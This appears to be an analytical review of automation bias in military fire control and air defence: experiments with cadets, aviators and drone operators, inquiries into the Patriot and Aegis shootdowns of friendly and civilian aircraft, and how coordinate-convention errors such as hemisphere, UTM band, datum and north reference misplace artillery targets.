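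The cadets may have resisted wrong advice because of their military training, but they differed from the civilians in other ways. They were all at one American academy, 72 per cent of them were men, and more of them were studying science or engineering. They also took the survey three years after the civilians, when AI chatbots had become familiar. The statistical model adjusted for sex, age and knowledge of AI, but it could not separate the effect of training from the effect of the later date. Students at American civilian universities surveyed in the same year would be a better comparison group. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove that training made the difference. Their results are still evidence against the fear that future officers are especially inclined to defer to a computer.

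Cadets switched answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that cadets match their trust to a system's quality. But the adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as the other one, so the cadets were responding to a claim about testing. An officer could respond in the same way to a manufacturer's claims about its system.

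Kahn and colleagues also report almost identical rates of algorithm aversion, 45.1 per cent for civilians and 44.4 per cent for cadets, and conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. Their figures do not support this conclusion. The AI was right in only about half the rounds, so 44.4 per cent of all rounds is nearly nine-tenths of the rounds with good advice. If the cadets had rejected the advice in all of these, their first answers would have been wrong nearly nine times in ten, which is implausible for people who got 77 per cent right in practice. The count must include many cadets who had already given the right answer and kept it, so the survey can't show whether cadets are less averse to good advice than civilians.

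### Army aviators and drone operators

The U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory tested 17 active-duty aviators, who had an average of nearly 2,200 flight hours, in simulators for *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025). In each of four five-minute sessions, an aviator tracked a target, managed resources, handled communications and monitored the aircraft's systems, all at once. Aviators could hand any of these tasks to the automation at any time, or wait for a prompt that appeared when their performance slipped. The automation was 90 per cent reliable in two sessions and 70 per cent in the other two.

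The aviators filled in one questionnaire about their trust in automation generally, and another after each session about the system they had just used. Neither questionnaire predicted how much they used the automation, and neither did its reliability. Their use of it depended on the work they had to do. They handed over resource management to the automation in 59 of 68 sessions and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they rated their workload higher.

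Task scores were about one point higher for every extra 10 per cent of the time that the automation was switched on. Using it more did not make the work feel easier, perhaps because the aviators kept watching what it did. Their reliance was therefore mostly useful, but Ranes and colleagues did not measure how often anyone followed an error. They also tested so few aviators that they could have missed a real effect of reliability. They suggest that the aviators considered both versions good enough, but five minutes may also have been too short to tell the versions apart.

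Wilson and colleagues ran an earlier, more realistic test at the same laboratory. Twenty-two Army drone operators spent an hour-long mission in the Army's own simulator searching for a high-value target in a busy civilian area. A new aid also reported the locations of enemy armoured vehicles, and the operators had to look at each location and confirm or deny the report. For half of the operators, 10 per cent of the reports were false, and for the other half, 30 per cent were false.

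Two standard trust questionnaires showed no difference between the groups, but on a single question, operators with the better aid were more willing to believe it over themselves when they were unsure. Tiredness also seemed to affect trust. The most tired operators trusted the good aid about 5 points more than the poor one on the trust measure, while the gap among the least tired was 0.4. This differs from what one might expect, which is that tired people would accept whatever the computer told them. The finding needs repeating, because Wilson and colleagues had planned for 34 operators, and dividing 22 people by both aid and tiredness leaves only a few in each group.

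These results suggest that questionnaires may be a poor way to tell whether a crew relies too much on its computer. The airline pilots who shut down a healthy engine also gave sound written answers about how to diagnose a fire.

### From the laboratory to the fire direction centre

The aids in these experiments were wrong far more often than a working fire control computer should be. The battlefield aid failed in at least one case in five, and the advice on aircraft was wrong about half the time. Because people tend to check less when errors are rare, the experiments may underestimate how often a crew would miss an error after months of good solutions. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that reported more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

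Other differences could make a real crew more careful. The crew knows its equipment and usually the ground, and it knows that a mistake could kill someone. The students with the Tomahawk printouts had learned the task that day and risked nothing by getting it wrong. But experience did not protect the airline pilots from automation bias, and it may not help a gun crew either.

These participants also made their decisions alone, whereas a fire direction centre is a team with a chief, a procedure and a deadline. Kahn and colleagues point out that soldiers may be following procedure when they trust a computer more than its accuracy warrants. Training an officer to be more sceptical would not give him more time if his unit has to fire within 59 seconds. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory.

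The experiments also provide little evidence about omission errors. In the aircraft survey, participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. The drone operators dealt with false alarms, which they could investigate because the aid had indicated where to look. A fire direction centre that leaves the previous mission's charge in its computer may get no alert.

For these reasons, the comparisons between conditions are more likely to carry over than the percentages. Wrong recommendations harmed decisions more than imperfect information did in two different military tasks, and the study of pilots in icing led to similar advice. This gives designers fair reason to be careful about ranking targets or units. However, the cadets' 8.3 per cent is not a sound basis for estimating how often a fire direction officer would approve a wrong solution.

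An army could measure this directly by inserting wrong solutions into ordinary exercises, with safeguards to stop anyone firing on them, and logging what each crew checked. At a realistic error rate, this would take a long time. If one solution in 1,000 were wrong and each crew handled 20 a day, 50 crews would need 100 days to encounter about 100 errors together. Researchers who have only an hour with each student must make the computer fail much more often.

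## Air defence crews and automated identification: Patriot and Aegis

An air defence computer aims weapons, helps determine whether an object in the sky is a target and, in some modes, launches a missile unless someone stops it. If it labels a friendly aircraft as an enemy missile, the crew may have a minute or less to notice the error. Inquiries into several shootdowns of friendly or civilian aircraft provide evidence about trained crews in combat, whom the laboratory studies could not observe. These cases are a biased sample, though, because inquiries seldom examine crews that doubted a false label and held their fire.

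### From radar echo to launch

The U.S. Army's ground-based Patriot missile system and its counterpart on U.S. Navy warships, Aegis, follow objects in the air by radar. For each object, the computer keeps a track, a running record of position, height, speed and course, and compares it with stored criteria. For example, a fast object heading straight for the radar may fit the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions.

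The system can also send a coded radio signal that equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. This is called identification friend or foe (IFF). A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with broken equipment would not reply either.

According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), Patriot and Aegis divide work between crew and computer in similar ways. A person can examine each track and label it friend, unknown or hostile, or the crew can hand this labelling to the computer. In semi-automatic engagement, the computer also identifies and ranks threats, and a person decides whether to fire. In automatic engagement, the computer fires at anything that meets the set conditions unless a person stops it.

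*Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019) describes a crew of three in a Patriot battery's control station. The tactical control officer and an assistant work with the computer, while the third soldier handles communications. A battalion command post coordinates several batteries.

The crew sees only symbols on a screen. In the time available, they can query the IFF again, look at the track's height, speed and course, ask another unit whether it has an aircraft there, or wait to see whether the track changes. The first two checks mostly go over data that the computer has already used. Asking another unit can add new information if the link works and somebody answers. Waiting is the simplest check, but if the computer has correctly labelled the track as a missile, waiting gives the missile more time to arrive.

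### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator. The aircraft was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq and had just begun its descent. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what the RAF's board of inquiry found.

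The battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards it. An IFF query got no reply, and the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. They had about one minute to decide.

Most of the evidence that the track was friendly lay outside the control station. The Tornado was flying at the published speed and height for a return to base, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery, and they had no data link showing the wider air picture. The board thought this picture would have made them more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly, even without an IFF response.

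The battery's equipment for querying Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, was working, but the Tornado didn't answer, most likely because a power supply had failed without triggering a cockpit warning. Ground crew had checked the aircraft's IFF equipment before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it had replied to any query during the mission. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used, and the board counted this as a contributory factor. The codes could have saved the Tornado only if the fault had left Mode 1 working on the aircraft.

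The IFF query was also a poor double check because Patriot's computer already treated the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile. A crew that queried the aircraft, heard nothing and felt more confident would be counting the same fact twice. The Tornado's failed IFF equipment corrupted both the computer's label and the crew's means of confirming it.

Patriot's criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were also very broad, because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The board considered that the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The crew might themselves have asked whether an Iraqi anti-radiation missile was more likely at that place and time than a coalition aircraft returning to base. But their training had concentrated on generic threats, with little on Iraq's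 own weapons or on recognising false alarms.

The crew could still have avoided the launch by waiting. The board judged that Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Battalion headquarters might have stopped the launch with a better link to the battery, and the planners of the return route might have prevented the encounter by taking account of the Patriot batteries' positions. The minister therefore blamed no single cause in the statement to the British Parliament (Hansard, 2004).

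Automation bias explains part of this. The Ministry of Defence reports that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and "trust the Patriot system", and such a crew is likely to accept the system's label as fact. However, the decision to fire was hardly a clear commission error, because the crew had very little evidence to contradict the label. They also believed that a missile was about to hit them. An officer approving an artillery firing solution rarely risks his life by taking another half-minute to check it.

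### The F/A-18

The second shootdown followed an attempt to prevent a repeat of the Tornado incident. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, led the laboratory's study of both incidents. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the computers in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

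Then electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer controlling the engagement from the battalion command post, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired.

The Patriot interceptor was fired at a ballistic missile that did not exist. As it neared the missile's expected position, it turned on its own seeker, locked on to a U.S. Navy F/A-18 flying there and killed the pilot.

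The tactical director could have prevented the launch by keeping the launchers on standby or taking the batteries out of automatic mode first. Patriot's operators can also halt an automatic engagement or abort a missile in flight. An Army board of inquiry concluded that the director had enough evidence after the launch to terminate the engagement, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft. He doesn't list the board's evidence, so his objection is hard to assess.

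His account of the launch itself doesn't fit automation bias very well. The director believed the false track, but preparing for a reported missile is a reasonable precaution. He misjudged what the computer would do next, because he either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. This mistake was deadly because the commanders' new safeguard had turned an order that sounded like preparation into permission to fire.

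### What the 18 per cent figure means

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives Patriot's fratricide rate (firing on one's own side or its allies) in the 2003 war as 18 per cent of engagements. Nine of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units were successful ones against ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed the Tornado and the F/A-18.

The 18 per cent figure is a share of Patriot's 11 engagements, not of the friendly aircraft it tracked. Calculating the rate at which it fired on friendly aircraft would require the number that flew through its coverage unharmed, which must have been far larger than 11. The figure is also not a reliable forecast for another war. Even if the 11 engagements were independent of one another, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 52 per cent.

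The average also combines two very different records. Every engagement of a real ballistic missile succeeded. Both times Patriot units fired at something they had mistaken for a missile, they destroyed an allied aircraft. A crew could therefore have had good reason to trust the system against ballistic missiles, but much less reason to trust it to tell a missile from an aircraft.

### Hawley's diagnosis

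Patriot's designers took the control logic for its automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard largely ran itself once someone authorized it to start, which Hawley considers reasonable for a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous tracks. Its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement short of stopping it, and the Army advised against using that mode when it first fielded Patriot in 1984.

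In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because a ballistic missile leaves too little time for a person to direct each step. The Army was convinced afterwards that the system had worked, although there were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning the Army about relying on automatic mode, but it had no effect. The Army then reduced the training and experience of its crews.

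After the 2003 shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train. Hawley traces the problem to how the Army prepared its crews. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the Army did not incorporate this finding into training or procedures. Crews practised set drills, and commanders took success at the drills as proof that crews were ready for combat. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Its board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to so limited a standard.

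Hawley argues that the operators did show automation bias, but that they had learned it. An operator who has never seen the system mislabel a track doesn't know what such an error looks like, or which figures to check if he suspects one. The Army had told operators to supervise the computer without giving them the means to question it. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever the rules require of the crew.

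Hawley's account is persuasive about the conditions in which the crews worked, and the RAF board independently reached a similar view of their training. It is less conclusive about what the crews were thinking. Hawley had predicted such an accident 11 years earlier, which is to his credit but also gave him a reason to interpret the evidence as confirming his prediction. His team studied two incidents that had ended in disaster and had no comparison with crews who had the same training, met a false track and held their fire.

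He also emphasises the automatic mode more than the Tornado case justifies. Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. That matches the RAF board's description of a crew with a minute to decide. Taking Patriot out of automatic mode would have prevented the F/A-18 launch, but the Tornado was shot down even though a person made the decision to fire.

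Patriot soldiers worry more about not fully understanding the system than about trusting it too much. Drzymala and colleagues asked 29 crew members, trainers and evaluators to rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission, and reported the rankings of 26. Incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked as the most harmful, with a mean score of 6.9 out of 8. Automation bias scored 3.0, just above the lowest-ranked problem, which was having one person manage the system's settings and control its fire at the same time.

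The soldiers were judging the possible harm from each mistake, not reporting how often they had made it, and people who defer to a computer may not notice that they do so. Warrant officers who specialised in the system were more concerned about automation bias than other soldiers. Drzymala and colleagues suggest that greater knowledge may have made them more aware of the risk, though the groups were too small to test this. The top-ranked problem included not knowing how an operator's actions affect what the system does, which fairly describes the order that brought down the F/A-18.

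Hawley has become less hopeful about human supervision as a remedy. In 2007 he wanted soldiers rather than the computer to make the firing decisions. By 2017 he thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to supervise a complex automated system reliably, because people are poor at watching for rare events and then taking over at once. By then the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong and taught trainees to question its labels, but similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. He still supports automatic engagement against a mass attack by ballistic missiles, which could overwhelm a crew that insisted on controlling every shot.

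### USS Vincennes

In 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, and killed nearly 300 people. The crew had mistaken it for an Iranian fighter. According to Kahn and colleagues, later analysis found that the ship's Aegis system had worked correctly and that its data showed the airliner climbing. Crew members wrongly reported that it was descending, which made it look like an attacker.

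The error aboard the Vincennes was not automation bias, because anyone who relied on the Aegis display would have reported a climbing aircraft. More scepticism towards the computer could only have made matters worse. The crew did not commit an omission error either, since the information they needed was there to read.

Stress and expectation are a better explanation. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian ships at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before. People who expect an attack can misread an ordinary display, or misremember a figure as they pass it on. Once a crew member has announced that an aircraft is descending, everyone who doesn't check the figures is relying on that colleague, much as a gun crew relies on an observer's spoken request.

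Kahn and colleagues present the Vincennes case as an example of bias against automation. That would require someone to have noticed the computer's figures and preferred his own judgement, but they report that the crew did not seem to recognise the information at all. The case is therefore weak evidence of algorithm aversion as well.

The right check depends on whether the crew misread the display or the equipment was faulty or misaligned. On the Vincennes, a second sailor reading the altitude aloud from the display twice, a few seconds apart, could have exposed the mistake. That procedure would not have revealed the faulty IFF on the Tornado, or the misaligned launcher used by the Iranian missile crew that shot down Flight PS752 in 2020.

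### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two U.S. Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets coming in to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, the Yemeni rebel group attacking the American ships. The first jet's two crew members ejected just before the missile struck, and both survived. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* details the Navy's investigation, which was released a year later.

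The Gettysburg's IFF had been failing intermittently, sometimes showing old data and sometimes failing to match its replies to tracks from other sensors. Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had deteriorated over the preceding weeks. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that it went down for about three hours that evening and came back roughly two hours before the shooting. The ship had also reduced its main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and a radar aircraft overhead was having trouble too. The Navy later found the IFF problem on other ships and spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

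These faults help explain why the jets appeared on the Gettysburg's screens as "unknown" instead of "friendly", but not why anyone then treated an unknown aircraft as an incoming missile.

Poor preparation made that step easier. The Gettysburg was in charge of the strike group's air defence but had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and had no part in planning that day's air strikes on Yemen. One official told the investigators that a joint exercise had lasted two days, with no time to repeat anything that went wrong. Crew members also failed to pass on what they knew. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch that took over while the jets were returning did not know about the IFF malfunction.

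The investigators still blamed the captain's judgment. They acknowledged that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it, but called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). They found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting, and that the admiral in command should have stopped the ship from firing on the second jet.

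The strike group's lawyer was the first to notice a problem, seeing friendly symbols on what others had labelled a cruise missile. Someone then radioed, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The Gettysburg fired both missiles within about a minute, so only an almost immediate order could have prevented the second launch. The delay was still dangerous because the ship had targeted a third jet.

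The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), gives a narrower explanation. It lists too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that nobody on the cruiser intervened firmly enough to correct a mistake, but it does not mention the equipment. Someone who read only this summary could conclude that a better crew would have been enough to prevent the mistake, although the next crew would have had the same faulty IFF.

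The Gettysburg case shows a kind of over-reliance on automation. The investigators described a false belief that IFF and Link 16 were working. Anyone who believed this could take the missing friendly label as evidence against the jets, when it reflected a fault on the ship. This is close to an omission error, because people could be misled by what the equipment failed to report. But relying on the equipment was unreasonable only for those who knew how often it failed. The new watch apparently didn't know, so the complacency, if that is the right word, lay more with those who knew about the faults and neither fixed them nor warned the people taking over.

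### Did Army and Navy policy make a difference?

Kahn and colleagues argue that the two services used very similar technology in opposite ways, with the Army biasing its crews towards the system and the Navy towards human judgement. The written policies do differ. Army guidance of 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. Montgomery, a Navy officer, writes in *Trust in the Machine* (2019) that standard peacetime practice is to set Aegis to require an operator's permission to fire.

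The evidence that Navy crews were more sceptical is weaker. Kahn and colleagues rely partly on a 1991 training manual in which the Navy warned that IFF equipment might be malfunctioning. That manual can't show how the crew of the Vincennes had been trained three years earlier. Under the manual's rules, if a contact didn't answer an IFF query, crews were to get as many aircraft as possible to look at it, but if time was short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew following this rule under time pressure would fire on a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, even if it doubted its own equipment.

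The two systems also had different jobs. In 2003 the Army used Patriot mainly against ballistic missiles, which leave little time for discussion. Montgomery's example concerns a ship on a peacetime patrol, where an accidental launch could start a war. She distinguishes this from wartime, when she thinks a crew must trust the machine to survive. Crews facing different threats and deadlines might rely on automation to different degrees even under the same policy. The Army's policy also changed after the F/A-18 shootdown, when the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its authorisation. Hawley reports that similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

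Counting shootdowns would not settle the question, because people without an automated missile battery also fire on their own side, and outsiders may be too quick to blame the automation. When three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March 2026, suspicion first fell on Patriot. ThePrint's *Not Patriot air defence system but Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down 3 American* (2026) then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot had fired on them by accident. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that another American aircraft brought down a U.S. F-16 on 4 December 2026. The military attributed this to "incorrect targeting", its new term for friendly fire, and is still investigating.

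In the Gettysburg shootdown, a month after Kahn and colleagues published their comparison, a Navy crew under a human captain trusted its identification equipment too much, as the Army's Patriot crews had. This counts against a simple contrast between the services. Their policies determined who had to approve a launch, but nobody has shown that the policies changed how often crews questioned a label. Giving Patriot and Aegis crews the same false tracks in a simulator would be a fairer test.

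## How hemisphere, sign and format errors enter coordinates

Unlike the air defence crews, who were wrong about what they were firing at, an artillery crew can be right about the target and still hit something else because someone entered or read the coordinates wrongly. A coordinate convention is the rule that gives numbers their meaning as a place or direction. It settles which hemisphere the numbers refer to, what a minus sign means, how to read the digits after a decimal point and which north a bearing starts from. Two people who use different conventions can mean different places even if they copy every digit correctly.

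### Latitude and longitude

Latitude is a place's angle north or south of the equator, and longitude is its angle east or west of the Greenwich meridian. People write the direction as a letter or a sign. Most computers treat north and east as positive, so Sydney, at about 33.9 degrees south and 151.2 degrees east, becomes −33.9, 151.2. Dropping the minus sign shifts the position about 7,500 km north, into the Pacific east of Japan.

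A sign error moves a target a shorter distance when the target is near the equator or the Greenwich meridian. A target 3 km south of the equator moves to 3 km north, only 6 km away, and the wrong point could easily be within range of the same gun. The same can happen with longitude near the Greenwich meridian, which runs through England, France, Spain and parts of West Africa.

Confusing one format with another causes other mistakes. A degree has 60 minutes, but many devices use decimal degrees instead. Sydney's latitude is 33 degrees 54 minutes, or 33.9 degrees. Someone who types it as 33.54 degrees puts the point 40 km away.

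The same slip with seconds is harder to notice. Suppose an observer reports a latitude ending in 45 seconds and the operator enters it as 0.45 minutes. The correct entry is 0.75, so the latitude is off by 0.30 minutes. A minute of latitude is about 1,852 m, so the point moves about 556 m. The error grows by roughly 12 m for each second reported and never exceeds about 730 m. The same mistake in longitude produces a smaller error farther from the equator, because the meridians converge. At 52 degrees latitude, the error in this example would be about 340 m.

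A computer cannot detect that 45 seconds has been entered as 0.45 minutes, because 0.45 is a valid number of minutes. It can detect the opposite mistake only in some cases. If someone enters 0.75 minutes as 75 seconds, the program can reject the entry because seconds stop at 59, but it would accept 0.45 minutes entered as 45 seconds.

### The UTM grid and its southern offset

Armies usually give positions in metres on a square grid, because a gunner can then find the distance between two points by subtraction and simple geometry. Documents from the 1940s collected in MapTools' *UTM & MGRS Coordinate System History* show that the needs of artillery drove the design of these grids.

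The Universal Transverse Mercator grid, or UTM, divides most of the world into 60 numbered zones, each 6 degrees of longitude wide. Within a zone, a position has an easting, which increases towards the east, and a northing, which increases towards the north. *Military Map Reading 201*, an American guide for soldiers and marines, explains that northings in the northern hemisphere count up from zero at the equator. In the southern hemisphere they count down from 10,000,000, which keeps them positive. A point one metre north of the equator has a northing of 1, and a point one metre south has a northing of 9,999,999.

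The same easting, northing and zone number therefore fit two places, one in each hemisphere. A target near Sydney, at 33.9 degrees south, is about 3,750,000 m from the equator, so its northing is about 6,250,000 m. Someone who reads this as a northern coordinate will place the target 6,250,000 m north of the equator, at about 56 degrees north, in the Sea of Okhotsk off eastern Russia. The two places are about 10,000 km apart, a quarter of the way round the Earth. This distance is the same at every latitude, whereas the error from a dropped minus sign shrinks near the equator.

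Images from the Landsat satellites follow another convention. According to USGS's *Why do Landsat scenes in the Southern Hemisphere display negative UTM values?*, the agency processes them in northern zones even when they show southern places, which then have negative northings. The Sydney point, for example, has a northing of about −3,750,000. Anyone who relabels the zone as southern also has to add 10,000,000 to the northing, and the USGS warns that changing only the label makes the coordinates wrong. If someone deletes the minus sign instead, the point lands at 33.9 degrees north. An investigator could therefore use the wrong latitude to identify the mistake.

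### Two meanings of the letter S

People can remove the ambiguity by adding a letter after the zone number, but some write N or S for the hemisphere, while others write the letter of a latitude band, as in the Military Grid Reference System (MGRS). The MGRS bands, most of them 8 degrees tall, run from C in the far south to X in the far north, omitting I and O because they look like 1 and 0. Band S covers 32 to 40 degrees north, which includes much of the United States, the Mediterranean, Iraq and Afghanistan.

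*The UTM System* (2024), a guide with contact details for the U.S. National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, gives an example at 38 degrees north and 92 degrees west, in Missouri. One software developer writes the position as 15N 587798 4206287, with N for the northern hemisphere. Another writes 15S 587798 4206287, with S for the latitude band. A reader who takes that S for "southern" will place the point at about 52 degrees south, in the Pacific west of Chile.

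The confusion persists in current software. Esri's *Enum UtmConversionMode*, a page for programmers who use the company's mapping tools, lists both meanings as settings. Coordinates that are correct under one setting can still mislead someone whose program expects the other.

A computer could often detect the mix-up by comparing the letter with the northing. Northings in band S run from roughly 3.5 to 4.4 million metres. If someone writes the Sydney point as 56S, meaning the southern hemisphere, its northing of 6.25 million metres is too high for band S, and a program could stop and prompt the user to check. This test fails between about 50 and 58 degrees south, an area that includes the Falkland Islands, because northings there fall in the same range as those of band S. A program that read a Falklands "21S" coordinate as a band would put the point in the North Atlantic, at a latitude within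 band S.

A full MGRS reference avoids the problem if nobody shortens it. Two letters identify a square 100 km across and replace the first digits of the easting and northing. An even number of digits follows, with the first half giving the position east within the square and the second half the position north. But soldiers often drop the zone and the letters when everyone nearby is working in the same square, and the remaining digits then match a point in every such square on Earth.

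The order of the two halves is also a convention. Swapping 4512 and 4688 moves a point by about 2.5 km but still gives a valid reference in the same square. In an eight-digit reference, an error of one in the first digit of either half moves the point 10 km, while an error of one in the last digit moves it 10 m.

### Datums and heights

Coordinates also depend on a datum, a model of the Earth's size, shape and position from which surveyors measure. Older maps often use a datum chosen to fit one region, while GPS uses a worldwide one, WGS 84. *Military Map Reading 201* warns that reading the same coordinates on a different datum can shift a location by up to 1,000 m. This can happen without a typing mistake if an observer reads a position from an old map and a computer treats it as a WGS 84 position.

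When the U.S. Defense Mapping Agency introduced WGS 84, it shifted the second letter of the 100 km grid squares by ten places to expose some datum mix-ups. A square called UT on an old map became UH on a new one. Someone who used the old letters on the new grid would be about 1,000 km out, which is hard to overlook. Without the shift, the error would have been a few hundred metres and easy to miss. However, the new letters also cover several regional datums, including the European Datum 1950, so confusing that datum with WGS 84 would not produce such an obvious error.

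Heights can also be measured from different surfaces. Maps usually give height above mean sea level, but satellite positioning starts with height above an ellipsoid, a smooth mathematical model of the Earth. The two heights can differ by up to about 100 m, depending on the place. Many receivers convert automatically, so a person who converts the figure again adds an error. A wrong height changes where a shell lands. If the target is 30 m lower than the height entered and the shell falls at 20 degrees to the ground, it will land about 80 m too far.

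A coordinate with many digits can look more accurate than it is. On the American 1:50,000 maps that the guide describes, 90 per cent of well-defined points are within 50 m of their true position. A soldier can still write down a ten-digit reference, which specifies a one-metre square, from such a map. The recipient cannot tell from the digits whether the position was surveyed or measured on a map with a ruler.

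### Three norths

Directions can be measured from true, magnetic or grid north. True north points to the North Pole, magnetic north is where a compass needle points, and grid north follows the vertical lines of the map. Because the grid is square and the Earth is round, grid north agrees with true north only along the middle of a grid zone and at the equator. At 52 degrees north, on the edge of a zone, they differ by about 2.4 degrees, which amounts to about 400 m sideways at a range of 10 km. Grid north lies east of true north on one side of the zone and west of it on the other, so a correction can have the wrong sign after a unit crosses between them.

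Magnetic north can differ substantially from true north. If it is 10 degrees east of true north where a crew is working, a compass bearing of 90 degrees is a true bearing of 100 degrees. A soldier who subtracts the correction instead of adding it gets 80 degrees, an error of 20 degrees. At 10 km, the shell would land about 3.5 km from the target. Forgetting the correction would cause half the angular error, 10 degrees, and a miss of about 1.7 km.

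The distance to the target is still right, so a range limit won't catch the mistake. Where magnetic north is only one degree from true north, the same mistake moves the shell about 350 m. A crew that trained there could make this mistake habitually without ever seeing it cause a large miss.

### The Earth's rotation

While a shell is in the air, the Earth turns underneath it. To someone standing on the ground, a shell in the northern hemisphere appears to drift to the right, and one in the southern hemisphere to the left. This is the Coriolis effect. For the sideways part of it, a simple approximation is:

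sideways shift = rotation rate × sin(latitude) × range × flight time

The formula follows from the sideways acceleration, which is twice the rotation rate times the shell's horizontal speed times the sine of the latitude. The distance the shell moves sideways is half this acceleration times the time squared. The half cancels the "twice", and speed times time gives the range.

The Earth turns at about 0.0000729 radians per second. At a latitude of 52 degrees and a range of 16 km, this rotation shifts a shell sideways by about 46 m, assuming a flight time of 50 seconds. A computer that has the right latitude but the wrong hemisphere will correct for a drift to the right when the shell drifts to the left, so the shell misses by twice the shift, about 92 m. With a flight time of only 30 seconds, the shift would be 28 m and the hemisphere error 55 m.

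### The gun sights at the Falklands

Physics textbooks have long illustrated this error with a story about the Battle of the Falkland Islands in December 1914. British gunners supposedly saw their shells fall 100 yards to the left of the German ships because their sights corrected for the Earth's rotation at 50 degrees north, while the battle took place at about 50 degrees south.

The arithmetic is reasonable. Graney (2022), in *Wide of the mark by 100 yards*, calculated a shift of about 50 yards, or 100 yards if the sights corrected the wrong way. But the earliest source he could find for the story was a 1953 book by the mathematician John Littlewood, who said he had heard an account of the battle from an officer who was there. Littlewood seemed to doubt the story. A popular textbook by Jerry Marion repeated it without his doubts, other textbooks followed, and Graney had included it in his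 own book before he checked it.

Graney relies chiefly on Spencer-Cooper's *The Battle of the Falkland Islands, Before and After* (1919), a naval officer's history that draws on the accounts of men who fought in the battle. It describes the British opening fire at 16,000 yards but does not mention any steady error to the left. Graney argues that the Royal Navy's gunners should have discovered the fault a month earlier, when the navy fought the same German squadron off Chile, also in the southern hemisphere. Graney also notes that one gunnery officer put the spread of the German salvoes at about 200 yards, which would make an error of 50 or 100 yards unimportant.

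Neither argument is decisive. The two battle-cruisers that did the long-range firing at the Falklands had not been in the earlier battle. Guns usually scatter their shells much more in range than from side to side, and Spencer-Cooper does not say which of the two his 200 yards measures. If the salvoes were long and narrow, a sideways shift of 100 yards could have been quite visible. His silence is not conclusive either, since he wrote during the war and might have left out a defect in British gun sights.

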